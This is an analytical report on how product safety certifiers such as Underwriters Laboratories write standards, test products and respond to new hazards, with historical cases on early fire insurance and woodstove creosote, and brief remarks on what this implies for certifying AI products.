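# How Product Safety Certifiers Respond to New Hazards, and What That Means for AI

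## What a safety mark certifies, and how to measure the delay behind it

In product safety certification, an organisation independent of both maker and buyer (a certifier) tests a product against written requirements (a standard) and licenses a mark for it. The standard covers construction, performance and labelling. The best-known certifier in the United States is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which an electrical engineer founded in the 1890s with the backing of fire insurers. Most UL standards are voluntary, meaning that no law obliges a maker to meet them, though an insurer, a retailer or a building code may. A laboratory can test only for hazards that someone has already written a test for, so with a new hazard there is a delay between the first injuries and the first requirement. The length of that delay is a fair measure of how well the system copes with new hazards.

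### From a sample toaster to a mark

Electric toasters are a typical case. Their standard, UL 1026, also covers slow cookers, pressure cookers and toaster ovens, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Household Electric Cooking and Food Serving Appliances*.

The maker first asks a certifier for a quote. According to UL Solutions' *Product Submittal Process FAQ*, the maker then signs a contract and sends samples and technical information. The contract commits the maker to later factory inspections, and UL Solutions, the testing company in the UL group, wants that commitment before it tests anything. UL Solutions' *UL Certification Process* (2023) describes the evaluation. An engineer studies the product's construction from schematics and a list of materials, a second engineer reviews that analysis, and a laboratory tests the samples. The tests may take place in the maker's own laboratory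 under UL Solutions' supervision.

One of the toaster tests covers a toaster that fails to switch itself off. A January 2016 revision of UL 1026 required a second control that cuts the power if the first one fails. A maker could leave out the second control if the toaster passed a fire test, described in the *Standard Update for UL 1026* from Intertek, a rival certifier that also tests to UL standards. The laboratory disables the normal shut-off and runs the toaster for 30 minutes with one slice of white bread, then with a full load of bread, then with one frosted pastry and with a full load of pastries. It repeats all four runs on a second sample. Two layers of cheesecloth hang 203 millimetres above the slots, and neither the food nor the cloth may catch fire. The pastry has to be strawberry, weigh about 52 grams and contain about 16 grams of sugar. The test is this specific so that two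 laboratories testing the same toaster reach the same verdict.

If the toaster fails, the maker gets a letter listing the requirements it missed and can modify the design and try again. If it passes, the engineer writes a report and a second document describing the approved construction in detail, and UL lists the product. An inspector may have to see the first production run before any marked toaster leaves the factory. Follow-up inspections then check repeatedly that the goods still match the sample. UL (2017) told appliance makers to expect unannounced visits, usually at least four a year. An inspector who finds a discrepancy writes it up, and the maker must correct the goods, remove the mark or scrap them. UL can withdraw the certification if the mark is repeatedly misused. The maker remains responsible for compliance throughout, and UL Solutions (2023) says the inspectors "countercheck"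 it.

The mark certifies that samples passed the tests in some edition of a standard, and that the factory has agreed to keep building to the same description and to let inspectors in. It does not cover hazards that the standard leaves out. A shopper cannot tell the edition from the label, which carries only the UL symbol, the word "Listed", the product's name and a tracking number. Somebody also has to check that the mark is genuine. UL Solutions has warned of carbon monoxide alarms, sold through Amazon, that bore its mark although it had never evaluated them.

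The edition matters because a toaster with neither the second control nor a pass in the pastry test could keep a valid mark for four years and ten months after the requirement first appeared in print. Intertek at first applied a deadline of 19 September 2017 to the January 2016 revision, then amended its notice to exclude toasters and toaster ovens, with a new date to follow. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2018) set that date as 24 November 2020, after which Intertek would withdraw listings that did not comply. By then the permitted lag before the second control cut the power had also grown, from 30 seconds in Intertek's earlier summary to 60.

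### Who writes, who tests, who accredits and who can refuse

People say "UL approved" as if one body did everything, but certification involves four separate jobs.

UL Standards & Engagement, a nonprofit, writes and owns the UL standards. It publishes more than 1,700 standards and related documents, and its *Safety Standards* lists UL Solutions, Intertek and CSA among the laboratories that may test to them. Under its style manual (UL Standards & Engagement, 2025), the certifier decides how to apply a requirement when certifying a product.

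An accreditor vouches for the laboratory that certifies a product. For equipment used in American workplaces, the accreditor is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a federal agency. OSHA's rules for private laboratories date from 1988, and it first recognized one in 1989, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. OSHA says it recognizes laboratories for specific standards, so a laboratory recognized for toasters may not be recognized for batteries. OSHA can also change how laboratories work. An October 2019 directive required them to audit factories without warning, according to *OSHA mandates unannounced audits* (2020) by FM Approvals, one of the affected laboratories.

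The last job is enforcement, which falls to whoever can refuse an uncertified product. OSHA also does this job in workplaces, and local code officials do it on building sites. According to UL Solutions, codes usually require that an independent third party has evaluated a "listed" product against identified standards, put it on a published list and kept inspecting production. Retailers can also decline to stock a product, and insurers can decline the risk, as fire insurers considered doing for the Chicago world's fair in 1892, according to Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016).

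The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency, can recall a home toaster or other consumer product if it is hazardous. But according to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, the CPSC cannot compel a manufacturer to follow a voluntary standard or punish it for not doing so. Much of the pressure on a toaster maker to get the mark is therefore commercial.

UL used to write standards and test products under one name. It moved testing into a for-profit company in 2012, and in June 2022 it presented itself as three organisations. UL Research Institutes' *UL Enterprise Launches New Brands* (2022) describes their roles: UL Research Institutes studies hazards, UL Standards & Engagement writes standards, and UL Solutions sells testing, inspection and certification. The first two are nonprofits.

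Ownership still ties them together. UL Solutions' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) states that the research body is the sole member of the standards body, which controls most of the votes in the testing company. UL Solutions put that share at 94.3 per cent in the prospectus for a share sale. The testing company took in about $3.1 billion in 2025, about 28 per cent of it from certification tests and 33 per cent from the inspections, audits and labels that follow. The standards body therefore has a financial interest in the market for tests against its own standards. Rivals can sell the same tests, which limits UL Solutions' advantage, but all laboratories still share an interest in there being tests to sell.

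### From an engineer's draft to a legal requirement

A requirement for a new kind of product usually starts as a draft inside the certifier. If customers want certification before a standard exists, the certifier can publish the draft as an outline of investigation and test against it straight away. UL's *Product Glossary* says that the testing company owns these outlines and that they "are not consensus documents", which means no outside committee has voted on them. Outlines can also last a long time. DIN Media's *Current UL Outlines*, a German bookseller's catalogue, has 293 entries, and at least two date from December 2006.

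To become a consensus standard the text has to go through a ballot under rules that the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) sets. ANSI does not write the standards; it accredits the bodies that do. Its definition of consensus, which LIA's *Z136 Consensus Process* quotes, is agreement by "more than a simple majority, but not necessarily unanimity". Most of what ANSI (2025) demands concerns procedure:

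- Anyone with a direct and material interest may take part, and no single interest may dominate.
- The standards body must announce the work publicly and try to resolve every relevant objection, with written reasons to the objector.
- Committee members must see the objections that remain and have a chance to change their votes.
- Participants must have a way to appeal on procedure.

ANSI lets each standards body set its own voting threshold and offers an example, which UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE) follows. A majority of the committee must return a ballot, and two-thirds of those voting must approve, not counting abstentions or negative votes on matters outside the proposal. ANSI's historical criterion for balance on safety standards is that no interest group holds more than a third of the seats. *ULSE Inc. ANSI Accredited Procedures* (2025) sets a third as the target and half as the maximum.

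On a committee of 30 where everyone votes, manufacturers with a third of the seats cannot block a proposal alone, because the other 20 members make up the two-thirds needed to pass it. Manufacturers with half the seats can. When turnout is low, a minority of the committee can pass a proposal. Sixteen returned ballots are enough for a valid vote, and abstentions count as returned, so if four of the sixteen abstain, eight of the 30 members can carry a proposal. "Consensus" here means that a standards body followed a fair procedure and met a threshold. It doesn't guarantee that most of the committee wanted the result, let alone that the requirement is strict enough to prevent the injury. An objector who thinks the requirement is too weak can vote against it and give technical reasons, but appeals under the 2025 procedures deal only with procedure and membership.

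Voting can be quick. The minimum ballot is 14 days, and a second round takes at least two weeks, or four if the text has changed in substance. UL Standards & Engagement tells the public to expect the ballot stage to take one to two months. In life-threatening emergencies, a faster route called the provisional standard skips public review. The committee still votes, but if it does not reach two-thirds, an oversight panel can issue the standard by majority vote. A provisional standard lapses within two years, so a fully balloted standard has to replace it by then. If a requirement takes years, the delay comes from noticing the problem, devising a test that separates good products from bad ones, and arguing, rather than from the minimum periods in the rules.

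More time passes after the vote. Under the same procedures, effective dates are a certification matter, so comments on them fall outside the ballot. A committee can therefore approve a requirement for a second shut-off on toasters without any formal say over when toasters that lack one lose their mark.

A voluntary standard becomes legally binding when a building code, a statute or an agency such as the CPSC adopts it, which happens last, if it happens at all. UL 4200A is meant to keep small children from getting at button and coin batteries. It became compulsory through Reese's Law, which Congress passed in 2022 and named after an 18-month-old girl who died after swallowing one of these batteries. An August 2016 revision of UL 1026 had already applied UL 4200A to many cooking appliances and their remote controls, with the same November 2020 deadline for existing listings. Certification therefore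 required those appliances to comply before the law did, and the law extended the requirement to products whose makers never sought certification.

### Response delay: four intervals from one starting point

This report measures response delay as four intervals, all counted from the first known incidents, because each stage of this path ends on a different date. The example here is an invented product, a rechargeable hand warmer whose battery sometimes catches fire. The first known fires were in March 2012.

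| Interval ends with | What counts | Date for the hand warmer | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A testable requirement | A laboratory can pass or fail a sample, if only against an outline of investigation | November 2012 | 8 months |
| A consensus standard | A balanced committee approves the text by ballot | September 2014 | 2 years 6 months |
| Enforcement | A regulator, code, insurer or large retailer refuses uncertified products | July 2016 | 4 years 4 months |
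| A measured fall in harm | Fires per product in use drop and stay down | December 2018 | 6 years 9 months |

A certifier could truthfully advertise that it responded to the hand warmer in eight months, while a fire chief could truthfully say that people waited nearly seven years. The two delays also need different remedies. If the laboratory had published its outline in two months instead of eight, but the law had still come in July 2016, makers who ignored the outline would have kept selling the same hand warmers to the same people. Harm took a long time to fall after enforcement began because a sales ban doesn't remove the hand warmers people already own.

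The events can also happen in a different order. A big retailer might have insisted on the outline in early 2013, well before the ballot, and enforcement would then have come before consensus. That is a reason to measure every interval from the first incidents rather than from the previous step.

The fourth interval is the hardest to establish. Suppose hand warmers caused 400 fires in 2015, when two million were in use, and 200 in 2017, when only one million were. Fires have halved, but the rate is still 20 per 100,000, so the product is no safer. If one million hand warmers then cause 100 fires in 2018, the rate has fallen, but cheaper batteries or a recall might be the reason rather than certification. Telling these explanations apart requires field-failure data, meaning records of how products fail in use, and estimates of how many are in use and how many of those are certified.

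The starting date is also uncertain, because the "first known" fire is the first one where someone recorded the cause as a hand warmer, and not just "a battery" or "an unknown cause". Where records are poor, the count starts late and the response looks quicker than it was.

AI raises the same question because certifiers have begun to sell safety certificates for products that contain it while people are still discovering how those products fail. I-Connect007's *UL Solutions Launches Landmark Artificial Intelligence Safety Certification Services* describes one such service. Software can also reach users much faster than a toaster can, so a delay that was tolerable for an appliance might allow most of the harm to happen before a test exists.

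## Fire insurers build a testing laboratory, 1893–1936

Fires were already common in American cities when electric light arrived. The Chicago fire of 1871 destroyed about 17,500 buildings, and a fire in Boston the next year destroyed 776. City governments did little to prevent more fires. Lytton (2014), in *Competitive Third-Party Regulation*, blames short public memories and opposition from developers and citizens who wanted cheap buildings.

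Wiring made the insurers' job harder because nobody could fully judge it by looking. *A Symbol of Safety* (Brearley, 1923), an admiring account to which UL held the copyright, explains that an inspector could see whether a wire ran correctly through a house, but not whether its rubber insulation was any good. He could tell that a circuit needed a fuse without knowing whether the one installed would work. Insurers therefore had to guess at premiums, and they risked overcharging everybody or charging so little that they might be unable to pay claims.

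Insurers first tried writing rules for electrical safety. In 1891 they and the electrical industry jointly issued a national set, which Brearley admits was not really effective. An inspector can't enforce a rule requiring good insulation if he can't tell good insulation from bad. UL didn't run its first test until more than ten years after the first rules, so the delay before a testable requirement was at least that long, and longer still if counted from the fires that prompted the rules.

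### A laboratory above a fire station

William Henry Merrill, the engineer who founded UL, first proposed a testing laboratory to his employer, the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers that turned him down. Chicago insurers brought him west in 1893 to inspect the wiring at the world's fair. He then set up a test room upstairs in a fire-insurance patrol station, with $350 of equipment and, according to UL's *Our History*, modest support from two regional insurers' organisations.

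Merrill's first official report, dated 24 March 1894, dealt with an asbestos paper that its maker sold as fireproof, non-absorbent insulation. He agreed that it was fireproof and rejected the rest of the claim. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, began funding him in 1895. That year he and his small staff completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test.

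Acetylene, a second new hazard, helped turn the test room into a national institution. The gas came into use for lighting in the 1890s, and the early generators that produced it tended to explode. Engineers in Chicago, Boston and Atlanta studied the problem for insurers, but their reports conflicted, so the National Board concentrated the testing in Chicago. Merrill's operation became a company, Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc., in 1901, and in 1906 it began to sell labels for products that passed its tests. By 1923 it had about 200 engineers and other indoor staff, and another 250 inspectors.

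Some of the early figures are uncertain. Lytton reports 50 million labelled products in 1915 and 500 million in 1922. Brearley, writing at the time, counts labels rather than products and puts the 1922 output at 50 million a month, which would be 600 million a year. Either way, the number grew at least tenfold in seven years. Lytton also repeats a claim that UL had published 75,000 reports by 1905 and had an annual budget of $300,000. That is hard to believe, because Brearley counts a little over 35,000 electrical appliances tested in UL's first thirty years, and $300,000 is roughly the total the National Board put into the company, according to the findings in a later tax case, *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner*.

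### How a voluntary label became hard to avoid

Lytton writes that fire insurers gave the label force by requiring UL-approved building materials as a condition of coverage, and that local governments wrote UL's standards into their building codes.

Brearley traces the pressure to carry the label back through the electrical trade. The owner of a building wanted insurance at the best rate. The contractor who wired it knew that two inspectors, one from the city and one from the insurer, would look for the label. The wholesaler stocked what contractors would buy, so the manufacturer needed the label to sell to the wholesaler. At a Brooklyn auction in early 1922, a case of electrical receptacles sold for $10 a hundred after the auctioneer assured the dealers that the goods were approved. When the buyer discovered that UL had not listed them, the auctioneer had to take them back and offer them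 again, and the best bid was $4. This is one anecdote from a source friendly to UL, but it's the closest thing there is to a market price for the label.

City inspectors had neither the time nor the equipment to test a switch, and Brearley says they were glad to leave all responsibility for materials to UL. But if UL's engineers missed a defect, the inspectors who relied on them would miss it too.

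Cheit (1990), in *Setting Safety Standards*, calls scores of "voluntary" standards coercive in practice, and some manufacturers did need pressure to comply. An address to the National Board, reproduced in Building Code Resource Library's *Fire Protection History Part 49.00* (2011), reports that only some fire-hose manufacturers were cooperating with UL's inspections and that all but one of the others were still negotiating. In 1923, more than thirty years after the first national rules, Brearley conceded that electrical regulation still differed between states and even between counties within a state, so enforcement has no single date in this case.

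The chain worked best for wiring and fittings, because inspectors looked at the contractor's work, and less well for appliances that a household bought after the inspection. UL's engineers once tested an electric toaster, meant to sell for ten cents, that had exposed heating elements and nothing to protect the surface beneath it. They stood it on a pine board with a square of asbestos in place of the bread, and flames enveloped it within six minutes. UL could refuse to list such a toaster, but it could not stop a shop from selling it.

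### Safeguards against leniency

Manufacturers paid for the tests, so UL was tempted to please them. Its best-known protection against this was to charge the same fee whether a product passed or failed. About half of the products submitted passed, according to a history UL published in 2016.

UL charged the same testing fee whether a sample passed or failed, but it still gained when products passed, because only their makers went on to buy labels and inspections. That income fell by 45 per cent between 1929 and 1932, and UL responded partly by simplifying its standards and removing mandatory provisions that it considered unnecessary. The 2016 history presents this as thrift and does not list the provisions. They may well have been unnecessary, but a certifier short of label income also has a reason to remove provisions that are needed.

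Other safeguards applied to individual staff. Merrill banned gifts from clients. When one relieved manufacturer gave four engineers a thousand-dollar watch each, they handed the watches to Merrill, who made the manufacturer take them back. In the larger regions, UL rotated its inspectors between routes to prevent what it called "unconscious carelessness".

Engineers could not award a label on their own either. They sent a favourable report to one of five councils, whose members came from insurers' organisations and from federal, state and city government and voted by letter. Nobody with a personal interest in the decision could serve. Unfavourable reports did not go to a council, so the councils could only check whether the engineers had been too lenient. The councils were more independent of the makers than of UL. Brearley's list of the 28 members of the Fire Council includes Merrill, one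 of his vice-presidents and one of UL's directors.

If a product failed, UL gave the maker a detailed private report and did not publicize the result. A buyer could see that a fuse was missing from UL's list, but could not tell whether it had failed the tests or had never been tested.

Factory inspection probably did more than any of this to keep goods up to the standard of the sample. Inspectors used a handbook written for each manufacturer, and UL also tested goods bought from shops and taken from finished buildings. One manufacturer with twelve labelled plants thought the visits were unnecessary because his own specifications were stricter than UL's. UL's inspectors found that some plants were ignoring his test methods and that none of his own inspectors were rejecting defective goods. Correcting all the problems took three years.

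In trades with many manufacturers, UL scored each factory by a system of demerits, which Brearley sets out in an appendix:

- Every failed test earned demerits, and failures in important tests earned more.
- Each test had a "critical point", a failure rate above which the penalty grew faster. For the saturation test on prepared roofing it was 6 per cent. A factory with 5 per cent of samples failing received 30 demerits, and one with 7 per cent received 48, where a constant rate would have given 42.
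- A factory that passed the critical point heard from an engineer, who tried to help it find the cause.
- A factory whose total reached a higher threshold received notice, usually by telegraph, that it could no longer use the label. UL then investigated, and normally restored the label once the factory had corrected the fault.

Each manufacturer also periodically received a table of everyone's scores. The table identified factories by secret letters, and a manufacturer knew only its own letter, which changed every time. It could see, for example, that it had 136 demerits against an average of 156, but not which rival was doing worse. Buyers did not receive the table.

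A roofing factory could fail one saturation test in twenty and keep using the UL label. The label meant that UL monitored the rate of defects and would act if it rose too far, but it didn't guarantee that every labelled roll was sound.

### Manufacturers pay, insurers govern

Insurers paid to build the laboratory, and manufacturers' fees later funded its operation. The two dates given for UL's independence refer to different things.

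The earlier date is when UL became financially independent. Lytton puts this in 1916 and says UL relied entirely on manufacturers' fees from then on, while UL's own history dates the split from the National Board to 1917. Lytton adds that Merrill incorporated UL as an independent organisation at that point, but the tax opinion in *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner* mentions no new corporation between the Illinois company of 1901 and one formed on 31 October 1936, which took over the old company's assets five days later.

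In 1936, a not-for-profit corporation chartered in Delaware replaced the old company. By then the fee business was profitable, and the old company handed over a surplus of $954,789, more than three times what the National Board had originally put in.

The insurers kept control after both changes. Thirteen of the new corporation's 15 trustees were officers of fire insurance companies, and the other two were the president and general manager of the National Board. The National Board also had one vote for each of its member companies, while every other member of UL had a single vote.

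In the appeal of the same case, *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner* (Minton, 1943), the court ruled that UL was not exempt from tax as a charitable, educational or scientific body. It held that insurers had set up UL for financial gain and that any benefit to the public was incidental: "It was science for the sake of business". The ruling was about tax and did not find that UL's tests were unsound. It does establish that insurers still controlled UL twenty-five years after they had supposedly given up control.

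### Did insurers keep UL honest?

A common reading of this history is that insurers made UL honest because they paid the claims when it made mistakes. Proposals to make AI developers buy insurance rely on the same idea.

If UL had passed a dangerous switch, the insurers whose officers sat on its board would have faced the claims. They therefore wanted accurate results, even though the clients who paid UL after 1916 wanted their products to pass. A certifier that answers only to its paying clients lacks this pressure to be accurate.

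But insurers can benefit from knowing a risk without reducing it, because they can charge more to insure a building they know is dangerous. They also weren't always eager sponsors. The Boston board declined Merrill's idea, and the National Board later worried about being drawn into lawsuits over wire, hose and acetylene equipment. Merrill complained that the National Board's publicity exaggerated how much it contributed to UL.

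UL also had other reasons to be careful. Lytton credits competition between brands, professional engineers, internal controls, a sense of mission and scrutiny from other fire-safety bodies. His second case, kosher certification, suggests that these can be enough without insurers. American kosher meat was notorious for fraud in the early twentieth century. Certifiers led by the Orthodox Union, a Jewish organisation, later made kosher labels on packaged food reliable by using salaried inspectors, a ban on gifts and payment to a central office. But they also had observant Jewish customers who cared intensely about errors and told one another about them. Insurers may have played a similar role in fire safety, as expert customers acting for a public that could not tell whether a fuse was safe.

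A direct test would be whether UL became more lenient once manufacturers were paying, but the only evidence is thin. UL's history gives a pass rate of about half, both for the period around 1916 and for its first fifty years as a whole. These figures show no sign that UL became more lenient, but the pass rate also depends on how good the submitted products were, which nobody recorded separately. The record indicates that insurers paid for the laboratory, created much of the demand for its label and kept control of its board, but not whether they made its tests any stricter.

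### Did fires fall because of the label?

Brearley writes that UL's work saved thousands of lives a year, but he gives no figures to support this, and his national figures show fire losses getting worse. American fire losses rose by more than 1,000 per cent between 1865 and 1922, while the population rose by 200 per cent, so losses per person rose to at least 3.7 times their earlier level. Higher prices and more valuable buildings would explain some of that increase. Still, losses were close to $500 million in 1921, fifteen years after the label appeared.

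Total fire losses are a poor measure of whether an electrical label worked, because they include fires from cigarettes, lightning and arson. A better measure would be the number of electrical fires per wired building before and after the label, but neither Brearley nor UL's 2016 history gives it. Brearley says that people used to blame "defective insulation" for fires of unknown origin and had almost stopped doing so. That could be because insulation had improved, but it could equally be because investigators had become more careful about naming a cause.

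The closest thing to data on failures in the field concerns lightning rods, which UL also labelled. Brearley cites an investigation of some 40,000 rural fires. It found that lightning caused more of them than all other causes combined, and that none involved a building "properly provided" with rods. But he doesn't say how many rural buildings had rods. If very few did, few buildings with rods would appear among the fires whether or not the rods worked. The finding would also be circular if investigators took a fire as proof that the rods had been installed badly.

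Large city fires did become rarer. UL's history says that by the end of the Second World War city business districts had stopped burning. By then a great deal else had changed:

- The National Board, with UL's help, had developed building codes after the San Francisco earthquake and fire of 1906.
- Builders had better evidence about which columns, walls and roofs would survive a fire.
- Firefighters had more reliable hoses and extinguishers, and more buildings had sprinklers.
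- Some states required schools to teach fire prevention.

UL's laboratory contributed to several of these. Its tests of building columns, published in 1919, and its standard furnace curve gave engineers a way to rate construction by how long it resisted fire. The laboratory may have done a lot to end the great city fires even if its labels on goods such as wire did little. Lytton concedes that there is no objective benchmark for UL's performance and relies on historians' general judgement that UL reduced the risk. Regulation was patchy, as Brearley complained, so someone could have tested this better by comparing electrical fires in counties that required labelled goods with those in counties that did not, but Lytton offers no such comparison.

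UL's tests, along with the efforts of the National Board and other fire experts, helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. UL's history says that this saved many lives, again without giving figures, and acknowledges that asbestos proved deadly to people who inhaled it during mining, manufacture or removal. Fire records would not have shown those deaths. Merrill's first report had correctly found that asbestos paper did not burn, but the test did not cover whether its dust was safe to breathe.

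## Woodstoves and the hazard the test left out, 1977–1990

UL's woodstove standard, UL 1482, left out a hazard that, unlike the danger of asbestos dust, fire engineers knew about and raised during the ballot. Cheit reconstructed how UL made the standard, using its successive drafts and interviews with UL staff, government engineers and outside experts.

American sales of woodstoves tripled between 1974 and 1978, and fires became common. Peacock's *A Review of Fire Incidents, Model Building Codes, and Standards* (1979) covers 11,534 home fires involving wood or coal heating that fire departments in 11 states reported between 1975 and September 1978. Peacock worked at the National Bureau of Standards, a federal research laboratory. Most of the fires were small. Where someone estimated the damage, it was less than $1,000 in 72 per cent of cases, but 40 of the fires killed a total of 65 people.

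Few of these fires seemed to be caused by the stove itself. Malfunctions and design defects accounted for 13 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for poor maintenance and 21 per cent for stoves too close to something that could burn. In Oregon, only two of 234 fires came from a defective stove. A UL spokesman told Cheit that findings like these were evidence that the standard worked. But the standard can't be the main explanation for Peacock's figures, because independent laboratories had certified no more than 10 to 25 per cent of stoves in the mid-1970s.

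### Twenty-five years of unpublished requirements

UL had been certifying woodstoves for more than 25 years when it officially proposed UL 1482 in January 1978. Its engineers tested them against an unpublished standard, or desk standard, which they had written themselves and which outsiders generally could not see. CPSC staff investigated woodstoves for several months believing that UL had no standard for them. Today an outline of investigation serves much the same purpose, but anyone can buy one.

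A desk standard began when a manufacturer asked UL to certify a product that no existing standard covered. UL's engineers drafted requirements, tested the product against them and revised the draft as more products came in. If enough manufacturers wanted certification, UL turned the draft into a formal proposal. UL therefore had testable requirements for the hazards in its draft long before the woodstove boom started.

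Most of the draft came from older UL standards. The three fire tests came from UL 737, which covered fireplace stoves (essentially woodstoves without doors). The rules on metal thickness came from a standard for oil-burning appliances. UL's records did not show the origin of the requirements in the older standards.

Other requirements, such as the rule that cast iron be at least an eighth of an inch thick, did not constrain manufacturers because they matched existing practice. Economists usually prefer a performance test, such as checking whether fire burns through the metal, because it leaves designers free to use something other than thick iron. But a laboratory can measure thickness in seconds, and a burn-through test would have cost far more. UL also let manufacturers use a different construction if they could show that it was equally safe.

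The performance tests mattered more for safety, and many of them were based on guesses. To test a glass door, the laboratory swung a two-inch steel ball weighing 1.18 pounds into it from a height of 16.25 inches. A UL engineer told Cheit that the test was meant to imitate an accidental jab with a poker, and that swinging the ball from about 45 degrees "seemed about right". An engineer at a glass manufacturer had never been able to get UL to explain the numbers and suspected that it had copied them from another standard. Cheit found a similar test in UL's standard for portable video recorders.

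The central requirement was not much better justified. During the fire tests, exposed wall surfaces near the stove could not become more than 117°F hotter than the room, so in a room at 70°F the limit was 187°F. Unexposed surfaces could not become more than 90°F hotter than the room. A woodstove expert told Cheit that some evidence supported these limits but that many others were plausible. When someone challenged the limits during the ballot, UL had no specific justification for them.

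A guessed limit can still be useful. The manufacturer chose how far from the wall to place the stove for the test, and if the stove passed, that distance went on its label. Buyers could compare stoves on the same basis. Cheit thought this was the standard's main benefit, and he expected the guesses to err towards caution, as UL's often did.

### Three years of comments

UL sent its proposal to manufacturers and to its Fire Council in January 1978 and revised it in August. It held a two-day meeting with the industry that autumn and circulated another revision in January 1979. By then only the wording of the warning label was in dispute. UL settled the wording in the spring and published the standard later that year.

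The changes were minor. The first draft specified charcoal briquettes from one named company, and the revision instead specified their size, weight and moisture content. After the Wood Energy Institute, a trade association, objected to the warning label, UL allowed smaller lettering and let manufacturers keep the label off the front of stoves with glass doors. It also asked for fuller installation instructions. Cheit concluded that the provisions most important for safety were all in the original proposal and did not change.

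UL then sought ANSI's approval through a postal ballot, known as a canvass, of 25 organisations and one professor. Members of five organisations initially voted no. The objections Cheit describes pulled in different directions:

- The National Bureau of Standards and the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body that writes fire codes, objected that the standard did not deal with creosote, a flammable tar that wood smoke leaves in chimneys.
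- A conference of building officials thought part of the fire tests was too weak.
- A society of heating engineers thought the glass test was too severe.

UL had a department of almost 50 people whose job included answering such objections. UL told people worried about creosote that research under way would eventually provide the basis for a test. But it had already dropped the subject after discussing it with manufacturers, on the grounds that creosote was mainly an installation issue. An internal memo from March 1985 confirmed that UL still had no creosote test, and one of its engineers told Cheit that UL had no plans to develop one unless the industry asked for it and paid.

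All the objectors eventually changed their votes. The building officials held out longest, and UL needed a six-month extension to win them over. After more than 20 months, ANSI's review board received a file with no outstanding objections and approved the standard without discussion on 28 January 1981. ANSI now requires that voters see unresolved objections, but this gives little protection if an objector has withdrawn in return for a promise.

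UL kept using the standard during the long ballot, so the ballot did not delay certification. UL officials told Cheit that they would have continued even if ANSI had refused to approve it. The ballot could therefore do little to delay a good requirement or to force UL to add a missing one.

### Dry wood, hot fires and no creosote

Creosote forms when moisture from burning wood combines with unburnt gases in the flue. It builds up and hardens on the lining, where a later hot fire can ignite it. The burning chimney can then set fire to the house. Damp wood makes more creosote, and so does a slow, cool fire, such as one damped down to last the night.

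UL tested stoves with wood much drier than ordinary seasoned firewood, often with almost no moisture in it, and with fires as hot as the stove allowed. Both choices made sense for measuring how hot a wall could get, and very dry wood is easier to standardise than wood with a moisture content of 20 per cent. But they also suppressed creosote. Cheit reports that UL's engineers could not produce any under their test conditions, whereas the National Bureau of Standards had produced it and measured the resulting chimney fires.

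Several consultants thought the tests might make the problem worse, because design changes that helped a stove meet the temperature limits could also make it produce more creosote in ordinary use. Nobody knew whether manufacturers had made such changes.

The number of fires the omission affected is uncertain. Cheit attributes about 60 per cent of woodstove fires to creosote, but elsewhere in the book calls it the second leading cause, without reconciling the two. Peacock listed the chimney as the equipment involved in 35 per cent of fires and the pipe connecting the stove to it in about 10 per cent. Even if creosote caused all of those fires, it would account for only about 45 per cent. This is a reason not to rely on the 60 per cent figure, but it doesn't disprove it, because fire departments may have recorded some chimney fires under "stove". By either of Cheit's accounts, creosote was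 a leading cause of the fires.

UL's engineers told Cheit that they would test for creosote if there were a way to do it. Creosote accumulates slowly, and the National Bureau of Standards had kept stoves burning for several months to measure it. A laboratory could complete all the UL 1482 tests in a few days.

Cheit replied that one independent laboratory already tested for creosote and used damp wood in an established, closely related test of stove efficiency. This is only a partial answer, because the laboratory offered its creosote test as a consulting service and so did not have to show that a rival laboratory would get the same result, which certification requires. Cheit also concedes in a later chapter that building up real creosote would take a very long time and that any shortcut would attract criticism.

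He argues more persuasively that a limit would have been hard to choose. Any maximum for creosote would have been somewhat arbitrary, but so were the steel ball and the 117°F limit. Unlike those, a creosote limit would have met opposition from some manufacturers.

UL also regarded creosote as the householder's responsibility, since people could avoid it by burning dry wood, watching the temperature and having the chimney cleaned. But UL did not apply this principle consistently, because one of its fire tests imitated someone burning a Christmas tree or a cardboard box in the stove, which is also misuse. Even if a householder causes a fire, changing the stove may be the easier way to prevent it.

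UL also risked being sued. No one had yet named it in a lawsuit over a woodstove. Cheit thought that would probably change if UL began treating creosote as a product defect, because people whose chimneys caught fire could then argue that UL's creosote limit was too lax.

Money was probably the main reason UL did not add a creosote test. UL had only 28 per cent of the market for certifying woodstoves in 1981, and its competitors tested to the same standard, so they could have used any new creosote test without sharing the cost of developing it. UL's total income from woodstoves in 1982 was about $350,000. An engineer there told Cheit that UL would test for creosote if the industry asked for a test and paid for it, which suggests that the technical problems were not decisive, but the industry had no reason to ask.

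A test becomes less realistic as a laboratory controls more of the conditions, and creosote was the most serious example of this problem. UL assumed that a stove would stand on a floor protector and connect to a chimney built to NFPA's specifications. When the National Bureau of Standards hired a mason to build such a chimney for its experiments, he said he never built them like that. Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, marked down one stove because sparks could escape through its air inlets. UL had found the same stove acceptable because the sparks would land on the floor protector.

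The Environmental Protection Agency set emission standards for woodstoves in 1988, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Wood Stove / Wood Heater Regulations*. The standards limited air pollution but set no maximum for the creosote a stove could deposit in its chimney, though stoves that burn their gases more completely should also leave less creosote.

### The CPSC's labelling rule

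The CPSC became involved because Adam Paul Banner, a retired chemist who sold woodstoves in Michigan, complained in a 1977 letter that many stoves came without information on how far to keep them from a wall or what kind of chimney they needed. The agency treated his letter as a petition and took almost two years to grant it. It proposed a labelling rule in November 1980 and approved it on 19 January 1983, according to the CPSC's *Consumer Safety Alert*. The final rule, *Provision of Performance and Technical Data for Coal and Wood Burning Appliances* (1983), appeared in May, nearly six years after the letter.

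The rule required a label and instructions on installing, operating and maintaining the stove safely. The CPSC had neither the money nor the expertise to develop its own test for a safe distance, so it accepted UL 1482 as a suitable method. The distance on the federal label could therefore depend on UL's 117°F limit.

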